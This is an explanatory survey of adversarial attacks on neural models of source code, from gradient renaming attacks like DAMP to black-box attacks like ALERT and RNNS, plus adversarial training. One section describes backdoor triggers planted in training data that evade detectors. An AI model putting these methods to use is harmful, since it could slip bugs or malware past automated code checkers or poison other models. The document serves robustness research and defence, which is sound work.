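# Adversarial robustness of neural models of source code: attacks, adversarial training, learned representations, abstention and guarantees

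## What it means to fool a model of code

A model of code is a neural network that takes a program as input and predicts something about it or writes more code. Programmers use such models to complete lines, suggest names, infer types and look for bugs. A model's adversarial robustness is the degree to which its answers stay correct when someone edits the program in a way that shouldn't change the correct answer. Researchers had studied this in image classifiers since 2013, and the first attacks on models of code date from 2019.

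*Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the neural network code2seq (Alon, Levy and colleagues, 2018) predicts a Java method's name from its body. The method loops through a list, compares each element with a target, and returns the position of the first match, or −1 if there is none. The network correctly predicts `indexOfTarget`. Ramakrishnan's group then added two logging statements, one printing "Begin search" before the loop and one printing "Found" at the match. The method still returns the same value for every input, but the network now predicts `search`.

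A reviewer might accept that name, but it is vaguer and is also a word from the first logged message. This suggests that the prediction depended more on words in the text than on what the loop does, though one example cannot settle that. In *Demystifying What Code Summarization Models Learned* (2023), behaviour-preserving edits to selected statements also easily changed the predictions of both code2seq and its predecessor, code2vec.

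### Three tasks

Much of the early work concerns method naming. In *code2vec*, Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) trained a network on about 14 million Java methods to predict each method's name from its body. For a method that copies an array back to front, the network's top prediction is `reverseArray`, with a probability of 77%. The task needs no manual labelling, because programmers have already named the methods.

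Type prediction is a narrower problem. JavaScript does not require programmers to declare whether a variable holds a number, a string or something else, and Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, trained networks to infer it. The networks choose among nine labels: four basic types, four kinds of function that return them, and one for everything else. Every variable, constant and intermediate expression has a type, so one edit to a program can make many predictions wrong. Their test set of about 1,000 programs involved 121,153 predictions. In their running example, a function takes a colour code in a parameter called `hex`. Renaming the parameter to `color` causes the model to label it a number instead of a string and to mispredict the type of a nearby call to `substring`.

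*Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* (Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi, 2017) introduced variable misuse, the standard early task for defect detection. One use of a variable is blanked out, and a network chooses which of the variables available at that point belongs there. If its choice differs from what the programmer wrote, the line may contain a bug. The paper's best model chose correctly 85.5% of the time, and it found a real mistake in RavenDB, an open-source C# project, where a test checked the variable `clazz` twice and never checked `first`. A compiler doesn't catch this kind of mistake because both variables have a suitable type.

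### How a program reaches the network

The simplest input is the program's text, split into a sequence of tokens such as keywords, names, operators and brackets. Many models split long names further, so `ArrayList` becomes `Array` and `List`.

A parser can turn source code into an abstract syntax tree (AST), whose inner nodes are constructs such as loops and assignments and whose leaves are names and constants. Both code2vec and code2seq use paths that run from one leaf up to a common ancestor and down to another leaf. In the statement `x = 7;`, the path runs from `x` up to the assignment node and down to `7`. According to *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (2020), code2vec treats each whole path as a single unit and selects a complete name from a list, while code2seq encodes each path node by node and generates the name one subtoken at a time.

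Researchers hoped that representing code as paths through a syntax tree would remove surface differences. Alon and colleagues show two methods that count how often a character occurs in a string, one with a `for` loop and one with a `do-while` loop. Their token sequences look very different, but some of their paths differ in only one node. However, names still appear at the ends of the paths. A method with 21 leaves has 210 pairs of leaves and therefore 210 paths, close to the average of 220 in the largest training set for code2seq. If one variable accounts for four of the leaves, renaming it changes 74 of the paths, more than a third.

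A program graph keeps the AST and adds edges to it. Allamanis and colleagues connect each token to the next one, and each use of a variable to the places where the program may last have read or written it. They also connect the variable on the left of an assignment to the variables on the right. Their graphs averaged 2,228 nodes and 8,350 edges. A graph neural network stores a vector for every node and updates it in each round using the vectors of the node's neighbours. Allamanis and colleagues run eight rounds, so information can travel up to eight edges, and a name in one part of a file can affect the model's prediction in another.

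The network represents each token, path or node label as a vector called an embedding, which in code2vec typically has 100 to 500 numbers. Training adjusts the embeddings along with the other weights, and inputs with related uses tend to end up close together. In code2vec, for instance, adding the vectors for the method names `equals` and `toLowerCase` gives a point whose nearest neighbour among the method names is `equalsIgnoreCase`.

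Training also needs a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. A common one is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right answer: a probability of 0.77 costs 0.26, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The gradient of the loss tells, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Training then moves the weights θ a small step the other way,

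θ_new = θ − η · ∇_θ J(θ, x, y),

where J is the loss on program x with right answer y, and η sets the size of the step. An attacker can freeze the weights and take the gradient with respect to the input, which shows which changes to the program would raise the loss.

### Which changes are fair

An image is already a grid of numbers. The usual rule for attacks on image classifiers lets the attacker shift each pixel by at most a small ε, too little for a person to notice. This bound guarantees that the picture still shows the same thing, and it allows tiny steps along the gradient.

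Program text is discrete, and a programmer can see every edit to it, as Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*. A point halfway between the embeddings of `hex` and `color`, for example, is not the embedding of any name. The length of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect on the program's behaviour. Replacing `<` with `<=` adds one character and may make a loop run past the end of an array, while renaming a variable throughout a file can alter hundreds of characters without changing what the program does.

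Researchers therefore define the permitted changes as semantics-preserving ones, which leave the program's behaviour unchanged. Ramakrishnan and colleagues take this to mean that the old and new programs return the same output for every input. No algorithm can decide that for every pair of programs, so in practice attacks use a list of rewrites that are safe by construction, such as turning `x > 0` into `0 < x` or renaming a variable to a name that nothing else in scope has. Which changes qualify depends on what counts as output. The logging statements in the opening example qualify because the return value stays the same, but a stricter definition that counted console text as output would exclude them.

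A label-preserving change keeps the correct answer to the task the same but need not preserve the program's semantics. Replacing the constant 2 with 7 may change what the program computes, but the constant's type is still "number", so the edit is valid for type prediction. Renaming `hex` to `color` preserves both the label and the semantics. Bielik and Vechev call the label-preserving changes a strict superset of the semantics-preserving ones. The inclusion holds by definition, because they require a semantics-preserving change to keep the label too. The larger set gives the attacker more options and makes robustness harder to achieve. It also has to be defined separately for each task. Changing `"get"` to `"load"` inside a method cannot affect the type of that string, but it may well change what the method should be called.

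Some researchers also cap the number of edits. Yefet's group allows one renamed variable or one added declaration, and Ramakrishnan's group allows up to k rewrites from a fixed list. The cap limits how much an attack can change the input, as ε does for images, but only loosely, since one renaming can touch every line of a method.

### Who makes the change, and what they know

Yefet and colleagues describe several people who might want to fool a model of code. A developer inside a company or an open-source project might want to slip a bug past an automated detector. A malware writer might want a classifier to label the malware benign, and someone promoting a library might want a neural search engine to rank it higher than it deserves. Each of them controls some of the code given to the model and doesn't need to tamper with the model or its training data.

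Renaming a variable in one method can change a model's prediction in another. In one C# example, a graph network correctly filled a blank in the method `Equals` with the field `DestinationType`. When the attack renamed the local variable `destination` to `scsqbhj` in a different method, the network chose `SourceType` instead. Both fields have the same type, so the wrong version compiles, and a reviewer who compared the old and new text around the blank would find no difference. This was a targeted attack, in which the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance. A non-targeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer and is usually easier.

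Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Yefet and colleagues use a white-box method, which they argue is realistic because an attacker can query a model, train an imitation on its answers and attack the imitation. However, they report no significant evidence that adversarial examples transfer between different models trained on the same data, so the success of such an attack depends heavily on how closely the imitation matches the original.

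Robustness matters even without an attacker. A type predictor in an editor runs again whenever the programmer changes the file, as Bielik and Vechev note, and renaming `hex` to `color` is an ordinary change. A tool that describes unfamiliar code in English is of little use if it gives similar pieces of code entirely different descriptions. But a developer makes a change for reasons unrelated to the model, whereas an attacker looks for the worst change available. Experiments by Yefet and colleagues give a rough idea of the difference. When they renamed a variable to names drawn at random from the vocabulary, with a few tries per method, code2vec kept 34% of its correct answers, compared with 6% when they chose the names by gradient. Random renaming also did a lot of harm, but random vocabulary words are stranger than the names a programmer would pick. Bielik and Vechev left robustness to the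 changes that developers commonly make as future work.

### Accuracy, robustness and attack success

Suppose a model makes one prediction for each of ten programs, and an attacker then tries permitted changes on all of them.

| Programs | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right |
| 6 to 8 | right | wrong |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | wrong |

Accuracy is the share of unmodified programs that the model gets right, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Robustness, as Bielik and Vechev define it, is the share of all programs for which no permitted change leads to a wrong answer (a model that declines to answer also passes). Leaving a program unchanged counts as a permitted change, so programs 9 and 10, which the model already gets wrong, fail. Robustness here is 5 out of 10, or 50%.

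The attack success rate is the share of attacked programs on which the model ends up wrong, and papers disagree about which programs to count. Yefet and colleagues attack only those that the model first got right. On that basis the attacker succeeds on 3 out of 8, or 37.5%, and what they call robustness is the remaining 62.5%. Counting all ten programs would give a success rate of 50%. For a model that always answers, a simple identity links the two conventions:

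robustness over all programs = accuracy × (1 − success rate on programs first right).

In the example this is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The identity helps when comparing published figures. In the experiments of Yefet and colleagues, code2vec had a robustness of 6% against the strongest renaming attack, meaning the attack succeeded 94% of the time. One of Bielik and Vechev's ordinary type predictors, which processes the program as a sequence, had an accuracy of 88.2% and a robustness of 44.9%, so it kept about 51% of its right answers. Even on the same measure, these results can't be used to rank the two models, because the attacks differ and because the type predictor chooses among nine types while code2vec chooses among some 200,000 names.

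A low attack success rate does not by itself make a model good. Attacks on a network that answers "number" to every question have a success rate of zero, but the network's accuracy is 30% if "number" is the right answer to three of the ten questions.

Method naming usually needs a score that gives partial credit, since a name can be partly right. Precision (P) is the share of the proposed subtokens that occur in the true name, recall (R) is the share of the true subtokens that the model proposed, and the F1 score combines them as 2PR / (P + R). If the true name is `indexOfTarget`, the proposal `indexOf` has a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8. The proposal `search` scores 0, though it may look sensible to a reader. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report how far F1 falls under attack, which can't be converted into a success rate without the individual predictions.

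These measurements also depend on how thoroughly the attacker searches. Robustness concerns all permitted changes, but a test can try only some of them; Bielik and Vechev tried up to 1,300 for each prediction. A failed search may have missed a harmful change, so measured robustness can be too high but never too low. If a better search had also broken program 5 in the example, robustness would be 40%, and the attack's success rate on programs the model originally got right would be 50%.

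## How attackers search for a change that works

Suppose a Java method has five local variables and an attacker can choose from 1,500 names. Renaming one variable gives 7,500 possible programs, and a computer can try them all. Renaming all five gives about 7.6 quadrillion. If the attacker can also add dead code, the number of possible programs is unlimited.

The edits also interact. Two renamings may change the prediction together even if neither does alone, so an attacker can't test every edit separately and keep the useful ones. The edited program must also compile and behave as before. Swapping two statements, for example, is safe only if neither depends on the other. Yefet and colleagues therefore allow only renaming a variable or adding a declaration, which are safe without deeper analysis of the program.

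### Why no fast method always finds the worst change

Ramakrishnan and colleagues proved that finding the most damaging sequence of transformations is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Those problems include all of NP, so few computer scientists expect a fast method that always succeeds.

An attack that always found the worst sequence of transformations could also solve a standard PSPACE-complete problem, which is deciding whether a computer with limited memory ever halts and answers "yes". This is because rewriting a program can imitate a computation. The name of an unused variable can store the entire contents of the computer's memory as a string without affecting what the program does. The permitted transformations can be chosen so that each carries out one step of the computer's work on that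 string, and the network can be chosen so that it gives a wrong answer only when the string shows that the computer has halted and answered "yes". Some sequence of transformations then fools the network exactly when the computer would eventually answer "yes".

The sequence in this argument can be extremely long, and nobody would build such a network. Real attacks use a few edits from a fixed list, but even eight transformations give 32,768 sequences of length five, not counting the choices of names and places in the code. Practical attacks therefore try only some of the possibilities, and they differ mainly in how they choose what to try next.

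### Following the gradient to a new name

DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), the attack by Yefet and colleagues, uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A network normally looks up a name by its position in a vocabulary, but the gradient with respect to that position can't guide the choice of a new name. It is zero almost everywhere, and adjacent positions, such as 4,017 and 4,018, hold unrelated words.

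DAMP instead represents the name as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the name's position. Multiplying this vector by the table of embeddings gives the same result as looking the name up, but the loss now has a useful gradient for every entry in the list. To push the model towards a wrong label y_bad, the attack computes

v′ = v − η · ∇_v J(θ, c, y_bad),

where v is the one-hot vector of the variable, c is the program and η is again the step size. The new vector v′ has a number for every name in the vocabulary, and the largest number marks the most promising replacement.

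The gradient gives a linear estimate of how each renaming would change the loss. If g is the gradient with respect to the variable's embedding e, then switching to a name with embedding e′ changes the loss by roughly g · (e′ − e). For example, if embeddings have two numbers, g = (2, −1) and the current name is at (1, 1), then a name at (0, 2) should change the loss by −3, one at (1, 3) by −2, and one at (2, 0) by +3. The attacker wants the lowest loss for y_bad, so they pick the name at (0, 2). A single gradient computation is enough to score the whole vocabulary. An older approach moves the embedding along the gradient and then finds the nearest real name, which may not be the best choice.

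Straight-line estimates are reliable only over short distances, and the new name's embedding may be far from the old one. DAMP therefore renames the variable, runs the model and checks the predicted label. If the label hasn't changed as intended, DAMP computes a new gradient and continues from there. The search's width is the number of top candidates it tries at each step, and its depth is the number of steps. Both were set to 2 for code2vec, so DAMP tried at most six new names for a variable. The search took at most a few seconds.

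A non-targeted attack computes the loss for the correct label and moves up the gradient instead of down, to raise the loss without aiming for a particular wrong label. DAMP can attack without changing existing names by adding an unused variable at the end of the method and searching for a name for it.

In one example, code2vec labels a sorting method `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. After DAMP renames the variable `array` to `ttypes`, the prediction becomes `contains`, with a probability of 99.97%. Keeping `array` and instead adding the unused declaration `int upperhexdigits;` changes the prediction to `escape`, with a probability that rounds to 100%.

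In non-targeted attacks, adding an unused variable fooled code2vec on 78% of the methods it had labelled correctly, compared with 94% for renaming an existing one. Renaming probably works better because it changes every occurrence of the variable, whereas the unused declaration is a small part of the input.

An attacker who needs one particular wrong answer will often fail. Yefet's group tried ten randomly chosen target labels, and the renaming attack's success rate averaged 39%, with a low of 17% for `clear`. The attack that adds an unused variable averaged 17%. The best targeted result was 89%, for the label `mergeFrom`.

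A much simpler attack, which uses no gradients, beat DAMP on four of the ten target labels, including `mergeFrom`, where its success rate reached 91%. It counts how often each variable name occurs under each method name in the training data, then picks the variable name most closely tied to the target label. Some variable names evidently push code2vec strongly towards a particular method name. The gradient was far more useful in non-targeted attacks, where counting succeeded on only 46% of the methods.

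Graph neural networks that looked for misused variables were harder to fool. DAMP's non-targeted attack succeeded 42% of the time on GGNN, the network of Allamanis and colleagues, and 16% on the newer GNN-FiLM. Its targeted attack succeeded 31% and 12% of the time, respectively. These networks read names character by character, so DAMP follows the gradient for each character and produces names like `scsqbhj`. Random changes to the characters fooled each network only about 4% of the time.

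The comparison doesn't establish that graphs make a model robust, because the models and attack rules differed in other ways. Code2vec chooses among far more labels than the graph networks, which pick from two to five variables. It also has about 350 million trainable parameters, while the two graph networks have 1.6 million and 11.5 million. On the graph networks, DAMP could rename only a variable that was neither the right answer nor the wrong answer the attack was targeting.

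Yefet's group also found a few additions that each fooled code2vec on several programs. Adding `int introsorter = 0;` made it label quite different methods as `sort`. But most changes that fooled the model on one program failed on others.

### Combining transformations: the k-adversary

DAMP makes one kind of edit at a time. Ramakrishnan and colleagues defined a stronger attacker, the k-adversary, which picks a sequence of k transformations from a fixed list so as to make the loss as large as possible:

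max over t₁, …, t_k of J(θ, t_k(… t₁(x) …), y).

Three of their eight transformations rename local variables, parameters or fields. The other five add dead code, insert a print statement, wrap code in a try/catch block, unroll a `while` loop, and replace `true` or `false` with an equivalent expression.

A gradient can help an attacker choose which word to print, but not whether to unroll a loop or insert a print statement, because there are no intermediate steps between those two changes. Ramakrishnan's group therefore separated the choice of transformations from the choice of words. Their attack first enumerates transformations and applies each to the program, leaving a hole wherever it needs a new name or word, which produces a program sketch. An inserted print statement has a hole for the text it prints, and a renamed parameter has the same hole at each of its occurrences. Unrolling a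 loop needs no new words, so it leaves no hole.

The attack then uses a gradient step to fill the holes with the words that should raise the loss most. It runs the model on the completed programs and keeps the one with the highest loss. With eight sketches, one hole in each and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, trying every word would require running the model on 80,000 programs. The gradient method needs only eight gradient computations and eight checks, which makes the attack fast enough to run during training, as its designers intended.

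The gradient estimates the effect of each hole separately and adds up the effects, so it can miss two words that are damaging only in combination. For larger k, there are also too many sketches to enumerate, so the attacker has to sample them.

### Searching without access to the weights

Companies usually run large models on their own servers and let users see only the output. Most research since 2020 has therefore looked at black-box attacks. The attacker usually submits an altered program, reads the probability the model gives to the correct label, and uses it to choose the next change. Each trial requires a query, so papers on these attacks report the number of queries as well as the success rate.

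The standard target models are CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, which date from 2020 and 2021 and were pre-trained on large collections of code. CodeBERT has 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Researchers fine-tune these three models for a particular task, such as detecting vulnerabilities, recognising an author's style, or deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing (clone detection).

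*Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of the first black-box attacks, the Metropolis–Hastings Modifier (MHM), which is based on a standard sampling method. MHM picks a variable and a new name at random and queries the model. It keeps the renaming if it brings the model closer to a mistake. If the renaming moves the model further from a mistake, MHM may still keep it, with a probability that falls as the setback grows. Accepting a few bad steps lets the search escape from positions where no single renaming helps.

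Random names often look odd, and *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) introduced ALERT to avoid that.

ALERT hides each variable and uses a pre-trained language model to generate about 60 names that would fit in its place. It ranks the variables by how much hiding each one changes the victim model's output, then replaces them in that order, keeping the best name for each. If that fails, it switches to a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of renamed programs and recombines the most promising. Against CodeBERT, ALERT succeeded 53.62% of the time on vulnerability prediction, 27.79% on clone detection and 35.78% on authorship attribution.

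ALERT has to query the victim to learn whether a new name helps the attack. *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduces RNNS, which tries to predict this instead. RNNS starts from a large collection of variable names taken from real code. An encoder E, trained independently of the victim, turns each name into a vector. To decide which variable to attack first, RNNS replaces each one with 16 short test names and measures how much the victim's probabilities vary.

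The search then keeps track of the direction in which earlier successful replacements moved. If RNNS has just replaced the name p with a better name c, it updates its running direction Δ and computes a point s to search around:

Δ_new = (1 − α) · Δ_old + α · (E(c) − E(p)),

s = E(c) + Δ_new.

With α = 0.2, each new step has a weight of 0.2 and the accumulated history has a weight of 0.8. RNNS picks the 60 names nearest to s, leaving out any that differ too much from the original in meaning or length, before it queries the victim model. It repeats this for up to six rounds per variable.

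Zhang, Ma and colleagues ran all three attacks on 18 fine-tuned models, covering six datasets in Java, Python and C. The numbers below are averages of their results over the 18 models.

| Attack | Where new names come from | Success rate | Queries per program | Variables renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | random draw of 1,500 words | 53% | 790 | 5.4 |
| ALERT | about 60 suggestions per variable from a language model | 50% | 1,021 | 6.0 |
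| RNNS | large collection of names from real code | 68% | 734 | 3.6 |

RNNS had the highest success rate on all 18 models but used the fewest queries on only eight. Its largest advantage was on GraphCodeBERT for clone detection, where it succeeded 41% of the time and the other two about 10%. It is much weaker as a targeted attack, and succeeded 6.4% of the time when it had to make CodeBERT predict one particular author out of 66.

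The highest success rates, up to 89%, were on vulnerability detection, and they may reflect models that had barely learned the task. Those models were only 64 to 67% accurate on a yes-or-no question, so many of their correct answers were probably near the decision threshold, where a small change could flip them. RNNS fooled the clone detectors, which were about 97% accurate, 40 to 47% of the time.

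*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) introduced BeamAttack, which beat ALERT in 87 of 126 comparisons of success, efficiency and the quality of the altered code. In *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, Wen, Hu and colleagues tested three sources of names, six ways to rank variables and seven search algorithms. Their best combination used RNNS with a genetic algorithm, chose names that kept the embedding of the whole program close to the original, and beat ALERT by up to 22.57%. Two of these researchers had also worked on RNNS, so the result isn't entirely independent.

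*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, 2023) describes CODA, an attack that looks for reference programs that differ only slightly from the target program but receive a different prediction. Those differences suggest which edits might change the model's prediction for the target, which makes the search much smaller. On 15 models, CODA exposed 88.05% more wrong predictions than CARROT, an earlier attack, and 72.51% more than ALERT.

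#### Inserting structure instead of changing names

*Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents GraphCodeAttack, which does not change existing names. It runs the model under attack on a set of sample programs, records the predictions, and then looks for syntax tree fragments that are common in programs with one prediction and rare in the rest. An `if` statement containing a comparison might be such a fragment.

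To attack a new program, GraphCodeAttack removes each statement in turn to find the one that matters most to the prediction. A decision tree trained to imitate the victim model suggests the code fragment most likely to change the prediction, and the attack inserts it beside that statement. The fragment has no concrete names or operators, so a second language model fills them in. The attack wraps the new code in a branch that never runs, and repeats the process until the prediction changes or it reaches a limit of 2,000 queries or 100 seconds.

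Nguyen's group compared it with ALERT and with a version of CARROT that renames variables at random.

| Task and model | GraphCodeAttack | CARROT | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship, CodeBERT | 61% | 49% | 34% |
| Authorship, GraphCodeBERT | 84% | 60% | 62% |
| Vulnerabilities, CodeBERT | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Vulnerabilities, GraphCodeBERT | 80% | 75% | 77% |
| Clones, CodeBERT | 40% | 11% | 27% |
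| Clones, GraphCodeBERT | 5% | 10% | 8% |

ALERT's results on CodeBERT are within about two percentage points of those in its original paper. The new attack did better in five of the six comparisons and worse in the other. GraphCodeBERT also receives information about how values flow between variables, but this didn't protect it on the other two tasks, perhaps because the data flow includes branches that never run.

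GraphCodeAttack makes large insertions. In attacks on CodeBERT's vulnerability detector, it added 56 tokens on average, equal to 57% of the original function's length, whereas ALERT changed about 13% of the tokens. Some of the altered programs may also be invalid, because GraphCodeAttack checks its output with a parser, which catches a missing bracket but not an undeclared variable. In C or Java, an undeclared variable stops a program from compiling even if it occurs in code that never runs.

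#### Spending fewer queries

In *Cost-effective adversarial attacks against Code LLM with model attention* (February 2026), Sun, Huang and colleagues tried to make existing attacks more efficient. They compared how changes that fooled a model and changes that didn't affected its attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the processing of the others. Successful changes shifted the attention a good deal, and both the size and direction of the shift mattered.

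Their system, ADVSEL, uses two small stand-in models to predict these shifts. One estimates how far an edit would move the victim's attention, and the other estimates whether that shift leads towards a wrong answer. ADVSEL sends only the promising edits to the victim. In tests with three existing attacks on five language models for code, it cut the number of queries by 35 to 43%, while the success rate fell by less than 1%. Running time fell by only about 21%, presumably because the stand-ins take time to run too.

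The black-box attacks don't need gradients, but each needs other resources. MHM needs only a word list and the victim model's probabilities. ALERT adds a language model, and RNNS adds an encoder and a large stock of names. CODA and GraphCodeAttack need a collection of programs similar to those the victim was built for, and ADVSEL needs its two stand-in models. An attacker who sees only the final label, not the probabilities, would struggle with most of these attacks, because a change that almost flipped the label would look the same as one that had no effect.

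### Does an adversarial program have to look natural?

ALERT's names come from a language model because its designers wanted code that a person would accept. Restricting the names seems to make the attack harder. In the comparison on 18 models, ALERT used more queries than MHM's random renaming and succeeded slightly less often. RNNS also restricts its names, and when Zhang, Ma and colleagues removed its limits on similarity and length, its success rate rose on every model, by 2 to 18 percentage points.

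The argument for keeping adversarial code natural is that an attack fails if a reviewer notices it. A user study in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* found that ALERT's substitutes helped produce programs that looked natural to human judges. Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, reached a much less favorable conclusion. They collected over 50,000 successful adversarial examples from four renaming attacks and used GPT-4 to score each from 1 (clearly unnatural) to 5 (natural). The criteria included whether each name fitted its role and whether an experienced programmer might have chosen it.

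MHM averaged 1.16, a similar attack called WIR 1.18, ALERT 1.94 and BeamAttack 2.33. In one example, which GPT-4 rated 2, an attack had changed `swapBlank` to `swapBlace` and the method name `copy` to `create`, although the method still called a function named `copyOf`. Mu's group concluded that more than 80% of the examples from leading attacks such as ALERT are detectable.

Both studies found ALERT's names better than random ones, but they differ on whether the names are good enough. The 80% figure probably overstates how often a reviewer would notice, because GPT-4 saw the original program next to the altered one, and a reviewer reading new code has no original to compare. Programmers also choose bad names themselves. In the three datasets of programming exercises that Zhang, Ma and colleagues used, the variables that RNNS replaced had original names averaging fewer than three characters,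 so a change such as `b` to `h` would be unlikely to alarm a reviewer.

From a security perspective, however, an attacker doesn't need to write natural-looking code. Someone trying to get a malicious program past a malware classifier has to fool the classifier, and may not expect anyone to read the code. Malware writers often obfuscate their code. Testing a model only with natural variable names therefore gives little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who uses unnatural ones.

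This reply is right about what a security test should permit, but strange names can expose an attack even when no person reads the code, because software can look for them. Yefet and colleagues tried a simple filter that finds the variable whose embedding is farthest from the average of the other names, and hides it from code2vec if the distance is above a threshold. The filter cut the success rate of non-targeted renaming from 94% to 26%, and lowered the model's F1 score without an attack by only about 2%. Mu and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model to replace suspicious names with sensible ones, and report that this defeated about 99% of attacks on clone detection, 95% on vulnerability detection and 90% on code summarisation.

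In the filter experiment, the attacker could read code2vec's weights but had no access to the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could search only for names that pass it, which would make naturalness a practical requirement in security as well. Natural names are the right choice for testing how a model handles ordinary programmers' code, because programmers don't rename `destination` to `scsqbhj` when they clean up code.

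### Hidden triggers in the training data

A backdoor attack alters the training data, unlike the attacks so far, which alter the input to a finished model. The attacker plants training examples in which some code pattern, the trigger, always comes with a wrong answer. The trained model then behaves normally except on code that contains the trigger. Early triggers were easy to remove, since renaming all variables to a standard scheme eliminates an odd suffix and program analysis eliminates a branch that can never run. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses triggers that rewrite code without changing what it does, such as an unusual but valid way of writing a loop. Rare patterns make the best triggers because few training examples pair them with a correct answer. With 5% of the training data poisoned,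 the trigger worked on CodeBERT at least 93% of the time in each of four tasks, while performance on clean code fell by at most 1.2 points. With 1% poisoned, the success rate ranged from 70 to 98%.

When the trigger was a rewriting of the code, four automatic detectors found on average only 18% of the poisoned examples for CodeT5 and 21% for StarCoder, a model with three billion parameters. They found 52 to 66% when the trigger was an inserted name or piece of dead code. Having a language model rewrite the code in a standard style disabled about 63% of the rewriting triggers, compared with more than 97% of the inserted ones. Search methods for fooling trained models can also be used to choose triggers. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (Chang, Huang and colleagues) uses gradients from a stand-in model to find triggers that fit the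 surrounding code and still work when the victim model is trained on a different dataset. The attack succeeded 73.2% of the time on average after defences had been applied.

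## Training on the worst change

An attack that finds harmful changes can also supply training examples. If adding two logging statements to a method makes a network name it `search`, one remedy is to add the changed method to the training data under its correct name, `indexOfTarget`, and retrain. Adversarial training builds the attack into every training step. The attack looks for the permitted change that most increases the current network's loss, and the network trains on the changed program instead of the original.

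As a formula, the goal is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of J(θ, x′, y) ],

where J is again the loss, and S(x) contains the program x and everything the attacker may turn it into. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: keep the weights θ fixed and find the version of x with the highest loss. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem: choose weights that keep even those highest losses low. Training alternates between the two because every update to the weights can create new weak points.

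Suppose a method has three permitted versions, and the network's loss is 0.3 on the original and 0.5 and 2.3 on the altered ones. Ordinary training minimizes the loss on the original, 0.3. Data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of programs to the training data, minimizes roughly the average loss, 1.03. Adversarial training minimizes the highest loss, 2.3.

If one version has a higher loss than the rest, it stays the worst after any small enough change to the weights. The gradient of the maximum loss is therefore the gradient of the loss on that version, and the other two can be ignored. Training on one version only works as intended if the attack finds the worst one. If the search stops at the version with a loss of 0.5, the update does not target the version with a loss of 2.3, and the network looks more robust than it is.

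Gao, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code*, developed a theoretical foundation for adversarial training against discrete program transformations. Their simple version of the method improved the robustness of every model they evaluated, against both earlier attacks and their own stronger attack.

### Doing the slow work before training

Standard adversarial training needs a new adversarial example at every step. For image classifiers, the attack that produces it runs on the same graphics processors as the training. Attacks on code usually have to parse and rewrite a program, which happens on an ordinary processor while the graphics processor is idle. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) reports that one strong attack on authorship models takes minutes to produce a single adversarial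 example.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues sped up training by applying their transformations to every program beforehand. They stored the resulting sketches, which had holes for the new names and words. During training, the attack only had to fill the holes, which takes a gradient step and no parsing. They also trained with a single transformation per program. With 10,000 programs and eight transformations, this requires at most 80,000 sketches, compared with about 328 million for sequences of five transformations.

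The training departed from the formula in two more ways. First, the attack chose the single most damaging transformation for a whole batch of programs, so a program that was most sensitive to loop unrolling might get a print statement instead because that did more damage across the rest of the batch. Second, the training loss was a weighted mix of the losses on the original and altered programs, with a mixing weight of 0.4, so that the network also kept learning from ordinary code.

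Ramakrishnan's group tested method naming on four datasets of Java and Python code, two of them from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions from open-source projects. They trained code2seq and a simpler network, seq2seq, which reads the method as a sequence of tokens. They compared ordinary training, data augmentation, and adversarial training with the holes filled either at random or by gradient.

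Adversarial training raised seq2seq's F1 score under attack from 16.2 to 32.2 on the Python part of CodeSearchNet. On the Java part, it raised the score from 9.8 to 29.7 against attacks that combined five transformations. The Java result is more surprising because the network had trained on only one transformation at a time. However, the five-step attack sampled only 10 of the 32,768 possible sequences for each program, so trying more sequences would probably lower both Java scores.

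Adversarial training also often raised the F1 score on unaltered code, whereas in image classification, making a model robust usually lowers its accuracy somewhat. One likely reason is that a network trained to name methods can do well on its training set by relying on a few telling words, and this works less well when the training programs are altered.

Code2seq gained less, and the cause is uncertain. It may already have depended less on individual words because it uses paths through the syntax tree, which would leave less to gain. It may also be harder to train this way. Adding a statement with two leaves to a method with 21 leaves raises the number of paths from 210 to 253, so the network must learn to ignore a sixth of its input for one added line. Wrapping code in a `try` block also changes the inside of many paths, and the gradient step can't make that change worse because it only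 chooses words.

### A less encouraging result on types

Bielik and Vechev tried adversarial training in the same year and concluded that it is not enough on its own. They collected 3,000 JavaScript and TypeScript programs from popular GitHub projects and split them equally into training, validation and test sets. They took the correct types from the TypeScript compiler. The 1,000 training programs yielded 139,915 training examples.

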